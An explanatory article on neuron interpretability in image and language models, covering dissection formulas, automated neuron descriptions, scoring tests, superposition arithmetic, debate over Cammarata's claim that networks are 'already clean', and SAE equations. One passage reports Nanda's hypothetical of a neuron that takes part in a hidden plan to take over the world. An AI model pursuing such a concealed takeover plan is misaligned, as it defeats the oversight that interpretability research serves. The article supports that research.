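Neuron 32 has the single label "red", with an IoU of 0.045. Its best three-label formula, "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", scores 0.058, and the ten-label formula, which adds throne rooms, telephone booths and buses, scores 0.069. Mu and Andreas looked at the photographs and described the neuron as responding to red things. The longer formulas fit better because they list places where red things appear in this collection and leave out other red pixels that don't activate the neuron. But "red" explains why these places belong together, and it would lead us to expect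 the neuron to respond to a red barn, which isn't in the lists.

At the extreme, a formula could list every photograph that activates the neuron. It would fit the collection very well but would not help predict whether a new photograph activates the neuron. La Rosa and colleagues therefore warn that adding labels can raise IoU artificially.

Mu and Andreas scored their formulas on the same photographs they had used to find them. A simple improvement would be to search for formulas on half the photographs and score them on the other half. If the gain from longer formulas disappeared on the second half, the longer formulas would have been fitting chance patterns in the first.

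New photographs from the same collection still wouldn't distinguish every pair of formulas, because they lack the same combinations of concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a neuron for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same score, because the two differ only on photographs of a ball pit in a dining room, and the collection has none.

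For neuron 21, researchers would similarly need photographs for which the three interpretations predict different responses. If the neuron detects rows of upright rectangles, it should respond to a radiator and ignore a fire station with a plain front. If it represents books and fire stations as separate concepts, it should respond to the fire station and ignore the radiator. If it detects bookcases and responds to fire stations by mistake, it should respond mainly to fire stations that look like bookcases, and later layers should treat those as bookcases too.

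### Formulas as descriptions

A defender of the method can reply that a formula describes when a neuron is active and doesn't have to be a concept. "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is a more accurate description than "water", and it has a precise meaning and a score that anyone with the same data can check. If a neuron responds to bookcases and fire stations, reporting both is more honest than choosing one.

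Mu and Andreas partly take this view. They warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, or a missing formula as proof that it doesn't. But they also write that neurons "learn compositional concepts", which is a stronger claim than saying that a formula overlaps with a mask.

Even as descriptions, most formulas are very incomplete. La Rosa and colleagues found that in a ResNet-18, three-label formulas covered on average only 15% of the area where a neuron was most active, compared with 14% for a single label.

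## Descriptions written by language models

Language models can describe hundreds of thousands of units in any words, whereas formulas can only combine labels from an existing list. Researchers call this use of language models automated interpretability. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They used GPT-4, a more capable model, to write and score the descriptions.

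### How the method works

A program runs GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text and finds the excerpts that activate a neuron most. GPT-4 then writes a short description of what the neuron fires on, such as "days of the week". *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that GPT-4 receives each token of the excerpts together with the neuron's activation on that token.

To score the description, GPT-4 uses it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of excerpts. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is the correlation

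score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which audited the results, reports that each score is based on ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random.

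In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 (0.6%). The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. OpenAI also acknowledges that the method ignores a neuron's effect on later computation. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be used to signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be used to count sentences.

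Researchers now describe dictionary features in the same way, using the feature's activations instead of the neuron's. The online catalogue Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers still score descriptions by how well they predict activations, while others ask a language model to separate texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. Some newer methods also use the output words a feature promotes.

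### What the top examples leave out

Suppose a collection has 100,000 sentences, of which 2,000 mention a month. A unit fires on 400 sentences. Of these, 300 have a month directly before a year, as in "June 2003", and 100 don't mention a month. The 20 strongest activations are all on months, so a language model describes the unit as responding to "months".

On the top 20 examples, this label has a precision of 100%. Over the whole collection, its precision is 75%, since 300 of the 400 sentences that activate the unit fit the label. Its recall is only 15%, or 300 of the 2,000 sentences that fit, because the unit does not activate for most months. The label "a month followed by a year" would fit the top 20 just as well, and if 320 sentences contain such a phrase, its recall would be 300/320, or 94%.

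Adding five random sentences to the test, as Bills and colleagues did, would rarely reveal the problem. Only 1.7% of sentences mention a month without activating the unit, so the chance that five random ones include at least one of these is

1 − 0.983⁵ ≈ 0.08

In the other 92% of cases, the score would not reflect the poor recall. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". A test that deliberately included "2001" would expose the error.

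### Scores that fail simple checks

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the difference between broad and narrow descriptions with a unit that fires on pets. They test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
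| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall alone can't distinguish it from "dog". (Oikarinen and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, use the two names the other way round, because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of scoring methods. Both start with a concept that fits a unit. The missing labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds false labels until the number of labels has doubled, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scoring methods on units from image and language models, and passed a method if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. The table gives the results on real units for some of the methods.

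| Scoring method | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top examples that fit | 98.7% | 0% |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on evenly sampled examples | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

The first row corresponds to showing people a unit's top examples and asking whether a description fits. Extra labels can't lower this score, since they can only make more examples fit. Correlation passes when the examples are an even sample, but fails when half are top examples, as in the method of Bills and colleagues.

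Most failures occur when the concept is rare, because the score then depends mostly on inputs that lack the concept and leave the unit inactive. This matters especially for dictionary features, since training encourages them to fire rarely. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, two influential studies of dictionary features, by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues, used a rank-based correlation on top-activating and random examples, which fails both tests.

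Randomly altered labels are an artificial kind of error, but replacing a concept with a real broader category gave almost the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the methods on units with a known function, such as the output units of a classifier. Correlation averaged 0.88 on evenly sampled examples and 0.66 on top and random ones, on a scale where 1 means every correct description scored higher than every incorrect one. The researchers present the two tests as a minimum requirement, so passing them doesn't show that a scoring method is reliable.

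### Testing the best descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them in sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated each neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the passages fit its description.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that matched their descriptions, and 50% of the passages that activated them matched the descriptions. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions are far better than chance but often wrong. For example, the "days of the week" neuron fired on a "Wednesday", did not fire on a "Thursday", and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration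 of Independence.

This test is stricter than OpenAI's claim that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. If a neuron responded strongly to days of the week and weakly to many other things, the description "days of the week" would be right about its strong activations but still do badly on this test. However, anyone who reads that description without the qualification will think the neuron is more selective than it is.

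Vague wording also makes some descriptions hard to test. More than 30% of the full set contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron is described as responding to "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on pasta.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. They selected neurons described as responding to numbers, verbs, times or places, and chose tasks that depend on these categories, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". While the model processed one prompt, they replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from another prompt. If these neurons carry the name of the country, the model should answer with the capital of the country in the other prompt.

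On most tasks, selecting neurons by their descriptions worked no better than selecting them at random, though neurons described as responding to numbers did better. Selecting neurons by how well their measured activations matched the relevant words worked far better on every task. The network therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but selecting by description failed to find them. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, but this is weaker evidence against the descriptions because other neurons may carry the same information.

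### The BERT interpretability illusion

A description can also depend on which texts the researcher used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated "neuron 221" in BERT's final layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat. A person who saw only one of these sets would probably have been confident about what the neuron detects.

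Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common this is with about 625,000 sentences from four collections. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether these were top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The patterns in the top examples were therefore real, but they changed between collections, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four.

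Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, whether or not the direction represents what they have in common. Both annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top examples for random directions, which is consistent with this explanation.

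In AlexNet, by contrast, random directions matched far fewer concepts than neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one entry in the vector BERT uses to summarise a sentence, and no nonlinear function acts on these entries one at a time, which may explain the difference. The study therefore doesn't show whether neurons in BERT's MLP blocks are better than random directions. Its warning about relying on one collection also applies to network dissection, where the labels changed with the photographs used.

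Some patterns did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. About 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, which is far more than chance would produce, so some directions do have a stable relationship with particular words.

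### Several descriptions for one unit

A one-sentence description of a unit that responds to several patterns has to omit some of them or be vague. PRISM, Kopf and colleagues' method, produces five descriptions of every unit. It samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, groups them into five clusters by similarity of content, and has a language model describe each cluster.

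To score a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it, and a program compares the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the unit more than a random one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Units | Best method with one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
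| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small dictionary features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope dictionary features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, but choosing the best of five descriptions after scoring them gives PRISM an advantage over methods that write only one. PRISM's average description was about as good as the other methods' single description for GPT-2 XL and worse for the other models. A fairer comparison would let the older methods write five descriptions too and keep the best.

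The score also doesn't test whether the five descriptions together account for the unit's activity, although the main reason for writing several is to cover more of what activates the unit. It only tests whether the unit responds to texts that fit a description. Scores of this type failed the missing labels test run by Oikarinen and colleagues, so they tend to favour descriptions that are too narrow.

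PRISM sorts every unit's excerpts into five clusters by their overall content, so a neuron that responds to one common word could end up with clusters about sport, law and cooking. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the five descriptions are, and treat a unit as having a single meaning if they are very similar. Seven people's ratings of eight units broadly agreed with this measure.

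*NeuronScope* (2026), by Liu, Miao and colleagues, lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of a neuron's top excerpts and splits them into single conditions, which a program groups by meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites a description for each group up to five times, guided by how well each version predicts the neuron's activations. Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three language models, and found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 groups per neuron, depending on the model and layer.

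Rewriting raised the correlation with the real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some rise is unsurprising because the method selects new versions by this kind of score. The only baseline with a score is NeuronScope without the rewriting.

The number of groups also overstates how many unrelated things a neuron responds to. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B received three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution, and towns of any kind. Each category includes the one before it. An older method had given the same neuron a single description: the names of certain American cities, often near a mention of a university. That description may be better, since it explains why "Rolla" is on the list.

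### Matching features to human annotations

Researchers can also start with concepts that people have labelled in the data and look for the units that match them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, for photographs in which people had labelled bird attributes or the objects in a scene.

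For each concept, they found the dictionary feature with the highest F1 score. They then found a group of up to three features, counting the group as active when any of its features was. Groups consistently matched the concepts better than single features. A "striped belly", for example, might involve one feature for stripes and another for bellies. But even the groups did much worse than linear probes trained on the image model's outputs, so the SAEs recovered only part of the available information about these concepts.

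A feature could still match a human label only because it responds to something that often appears in the same photographs as the labelled concept. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, matches improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. So a feature that matches human labels on ordinary photographs may not follow the concept when only the concept changes.

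Klotz and colleagues also scored an SAE with random weights. Their matching score fell clearly and their editing score dropped to near zero, as both should. An existing measure of whether each feature has a single meaning barely changed, and a measure of how well an SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The editing test is stronger evidence that a feature detects a concept than a match on ordinary photographs, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the feature, because Klotz and colleagues changed the pictures and not the features. Their method also can't assess a feature that responds to something nobody annotated.

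## Neurons that respond to several things

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It has been the standard example of a polysemantic neuron since Olah and colleagues described it in 2020. One explanation is that the network had too few neurons and packed unrelated features into this one. Another is that the neuron responds to a pattern that cats and cars share and that researchers overlooked for years. Researchers have to untangle a network's neurons before studying them if packing is common, but they may only need to correct the neurons' labels if overlooked patterns are common.

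### How two neurons can carry three features

Packing of this kind is superposition, and some simple arithmetic is enough to show how it works.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to pass on whether a picture contains a cat face (a), an umbrella (b) or the front of a car (c). Each letter is 1 if the thing is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. The two activations are

h₁ = a + c

h₂ = b + c

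The next layer can recover the three features by using ReLU:

cat = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

umbrella = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

car = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

| Picture contains | h₁ | h₂ | cat | umbrella | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Umbrella | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat face and car front | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat face and umbrella | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

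In the last row, a cat with an umbrella produces the same activations as a car, so the next layer wrongly detects a car and misses both the cat and the umbrella.

How much these mistakes matter depends on how often they happen. If each thing appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, the packed layer makes about 3 mistakes in 10,000 pictures. A layer with one neuron for cats and one for umbrellas would miss every car and make 100 mistakes. But if each thing appeared in half of all pictures, the packed layer would average five mistakes in every eight pictures, and the layer with no neuron for cars would average only four. This is why the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained stored extra features only when the features were rare.

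*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the idea from Astral Codex Ten, describes how two neurons can represent five concepts by also using intermediate activations. For example, "dog" is represented by an activation of 0.5 on one neuron and 0 on the other. This scheme can lead to the same kind of mistake, since "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

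A researcher who collected the top examples for the first neuron in the table would find cats and cars. The researcher would learn nothing about cats or cars from this pairing, because the arrangement would work just as well with the umbrella and the car swapped. If superposition explains neuron 4e:55, then "cat or car" describes an arbitrary result of how the model stores concepts, and researchers should label combinations of neurons instead, such as the one that recovers "cat" above.

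### The V-shaped contour

Nick Cammarata rejects this explanation for InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026 and calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire. He co-wrote the 2020 article that made neuron 4e:55 famous and started the 2023 project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay, quotes Cammarata's account of looking again at a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times. He spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show, and almost immediately saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

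The neuron also responds to other images that fit this description. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* lists V-shaped flames and fox faces, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Rounded shapes push the neuron's activation the other way, according to the IBTimes UK article. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell leave it inactive.

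A neuron that combined a cat detector with a car detector wouldn't be expected to respond to flames or pool tables, so these responses are evidence for the V shape. However, the V shape can't be the whole description. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature underlying both. The images that Olah and colleagues optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers and shiny metal, which suggests that it responds more strongly to some V shapes than others. A full description would also have to account for the cat legs.

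Cammarata also questions the example for which the 2020 article introduced the word "superposition", in which information from a car neuron seems to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. In the arithmetic above, packing cars into both neurons is useful only because a later layer recovers them by computing h₁ + h₂ − 1. Cammarata says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination of dog neurons in this way, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape. This removes one piece of evidence for superposition in image networks, though it doesn't show that other networks never use it.

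Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, smaller networks should mix more unrelated things because they have less room. Instead, he found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is good evidence against superposition in these networks, if others agree with his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

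Even if every neuron had one meaning, a model could still have superposition elsewhere. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each adds an output vector to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. If more than 1,600 of these vectors stand for different things, some must overlap. The title of a forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, makes the same distinction.

### Recursive generalization

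Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to more than one thing. He explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that has learned to detect one thing starts to detect a related thing, and later something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

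Both explanations allow a neuron to respond to things with no obvious connection, but they make different predictions about how those responses develop during training. With superposition, a neuron can start responding to anything that seldom occurs together with the things it already responds to. With recursive generalization, each new response should resemble an earlier one. Researchers can check this by saving copies of a network during training. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, he saw them gain responses similar to those they already had. This is better evidence than an explanation invented after training, because the order in which the responses appeared could have contradicted it. If he is right, these neurons are polysemantic in the linguists' sense too, since their meanings are related.

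The idea explains nothing if any chain of associations is allowed. Cats are related to mice, mice to computers and computers to modern cars, so a chain could also connect cats with cars that way. A chain explains a neuron's responses only if there is evidence for each link, for example that the neuron responded to the intermediate cases first.

### What the audits counted

Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

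A pole, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines it, is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in Qwen and many other recent models have two poles because of how they compute their activation:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

Here "gate" and "up" are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When the gate is strongly positive, the activation can be strongly positive or negative, depending on the sign of "up". A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Quite different texts can produce the positive and negative activations.

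| Model | Sample | Share | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% | The project's most generous measure of whether a neuron is interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | About 70% | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 70% comes from Hindustan Times and the other two figures from the essay. The figures don't measure the same thing, although news reports often present them as progress from about 2% to 90%. thezvi also points out this difference, but he considers the work an important contribution.

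Qwen3-32B is much newer than GPT-2 XL, and the audit counts poles instead of neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even these neurons can have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

The two figures for GPT-2 XL are easier to compare because they concern the same model. The difference between them is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for a random sample of 500 is only about four percentage points. But the 2023 project tested whether GPT-4's descriptions could predict a neuron's activations, so a neuron with one clear function would fail if GPT-4 described it badly. The 2026 figure is based on judging whether the neuron has one main meaning, which leaves more room for exceptions. The increase therefore reflects both better tools and a different question, and the published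 figures don't show how much each contributed.

Cammarata cites another low figure, from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer language model, and it has the same problem. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, so the score depends on the rater as well as on the neuron.

Cammarata warns against relying on his percentages. They change with the layer, with how many weak activations one includes, and with what one counts as a single thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but these samples were small.

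In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how many neurons it takes to detect one concept. They trained probes that could use only k neurons and varied k. In the example with two neurons and three features, about half the cat detections from a probe limited to h₁ would be wrong, because cars are as common as cats. A probe with both neurons would almost always be right. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computation as dictionary features from SAEs. This is surprising if one expects models to spread every concept over many neurons. The neurons on a short list may still be hard to label.

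### When a shared property explains a neuron

The argument about neuron 4e:55 depends on the idea that a property shared by all its examples reveals what it responds to. But any set of pictures shares some property. Suppose a person could think of 10,000 properties, each true of a random 20% of pictures. For any five pictures, about three of these properties will be true of all five by chance:

10,000 × 0.2⁵ = 3.2

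Finding a shared property after looking at the pictures is therefore weak evidence. But once the person has chosen a property, the probability that five new pictures will all fit it by chance is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. So the new cases that a unifying description correctly predicts are much stronger evidence for it than the cases that suggested it.

The test is easier to pass by chance when the property is vague. If half of all pictures contain a V shape somewhere, there is a 1 in 32 chance that five new ones all will. The test also has to include pictures that shouldn't activate the neuron, which is why the Dobermann and the rounded shapes matter. If neuron 4e:55 responds mainly to V shapes, a fox should activate it more than a flat-faced Persian cat does, and a plain drawing of a V should activate it at least somewhat. If it combines a cat detector and a car detector, the Persian cat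 should activate it more than the fox does, and the drawing shouldn't activate it at all.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's report, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch.

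Cammarata gives part of his answer in the essay. He doesn't think the exact percentage matters much, and considers it more important to know why things share a neuron. That is reasonable, but "one main job" still needs a definition that other people could apply with similar results.

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to providing one. Working with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use it, then grouped these connections into "modes". A mode is a set of occasions on which the neuron does a similar job in the network, even if the texts that activate it look different. Most neurons had a single mode or one with overwhelmingly more causal influence than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode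 for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also tested whether short descriptions of the neurons make correct predictions:

- A language model that had only the description could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- They removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
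- They used the description to write new texts, some of which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems, because random passages seldom include ones that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, which would show that the description is too broad. The new texts are better evidence, since texts based on a wrong description would be unlikely to produce record activations. But they don't show that the description covers everything that activates the neuron.

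Hindustan Times reports a similar worry from Nanda, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they have found all of it. He imagines a neuron that represents pointed objects but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The label "pointed objects" would be correct but would leave out the neuron's part in the plan.

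Cammarata's essay has a partial reply, which thezvi quotes. As researchers describe more of a network, their explanation of each neuron has to fit their explanations of its neighbours, so mistakes become easier to notice. But this helps only if researchers have described the relevant neighbours, and checking every combination of neurons would be impossible even in a small model. Most of that work is still to be done, if Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center is right. According to *Media Monitor*, he puts the share of the leading models' internals that researchers understand at below 0.01%.

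### Polysemantic for whom

Two observers may disagree about whether a neuron is polysemantic, because the definition refers to the observer's vocabulary. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". In one case thezvi quotes, a neuron in a leading language model responded mostly to the letters "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. He then decoded the addresses and found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led to "pr". An observer who could read Base64 and Bengali would not have considered the neuron polysemantic.

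A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the same difficulty with an imaginary case. A model has a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, and the researcher examining it hasn't studied much thermodynamics. The examples that activate the direction would look unrelated to the researcher, even though it has a precise meaning. Similarly, a beginner can't always recognise the concepts an expert is using.

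A neuron's effect on the model's output can also reveal a connection that isn't obvious from its inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John. Cammarata had a similar problem with a neuron for the *Titanic*. It seemed to have unrelated functions because his tool used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word.

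Shone and Dunlap looked at the outputs of neurons more generally and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A study of inputs would find much more mixing, partly because it answers a different question. The "John" neuron counts as unmixed by Shone and Dunlap's measure because it helps produce a single name, but it would count as mixed if the question were who or what the text is about, since John the Ripper and John the Evangelist are different concepts.

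An observer can also give a neuron a single meaning just by inventing a word for the things it responds to. If "carcat" means anything that is either a car front or a cat's face, neuron 4e:55 has one meaning by definition. "V shape" is a better candidate because it also predicts responses to foxes and flames. The words available to an observer affect whether a neuron counts as polysemantic, but not whether a given description predicts its next activation.

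### Strong and weak activations

The number of things a neuron responds to also depends on how strong a response must be to count. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of the image neurons they studied responded to unrelated concepts in at least one of five activation ranges. An auditor who looked only at the top range would miss many of these.

Cammarata agrees that weak activations broaden what a neuron responds to, but he finds that they mostly add related things. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to technology of the period, such as steam engines. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because he and La Rosa and colleagues worked mainly on different networks, and "related" is again a matter of judgement.

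Weak activations are harder to label, but this would matter less if the model hardly used them. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. They found that neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

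inneratom-ai repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, measuring what share of the neurons each had to keep so that the loss rose by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Larger models therefore use a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but even the largest Gemma 3 model needs well over twice the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported. The number of neurons also increased about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, so a person who wanted to explain one prediction would have more neurons to understand.

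These tests compare neurons with one another on the same token, so a neuron that the model's output depends on may still be in the weaker part of its own range. A small average rise in loss can also hide larger effects on rare inputs. An auditor could address both problems by stating the range a label covers, such as "the *Titanic*, above the 97th percentile", and testing separately how removing activations below that range changes the model's output.

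## How dictionary size changes the features found

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) decide how many dictionary features it can learn and how many can be active at once. Both choices affect which features are available to label.

Training the language model to have cleaner neurons would avoid these choices. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Training to predict text can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both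 A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. SAEs are trained to minimise squared error instead, and Bricken and colleagues expected this to avoid the problem.

### The SAE equations

For an activation vector x, their SAE computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix Wₑ belongs to one feature and contains the weights the encoder uses to sum the coordinates of x. Applying ReLU to the results gives f, the list of feature activations. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activations to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. The vectors b_d and bₑ are learned constants. So each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the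 reconstruction when it fires.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

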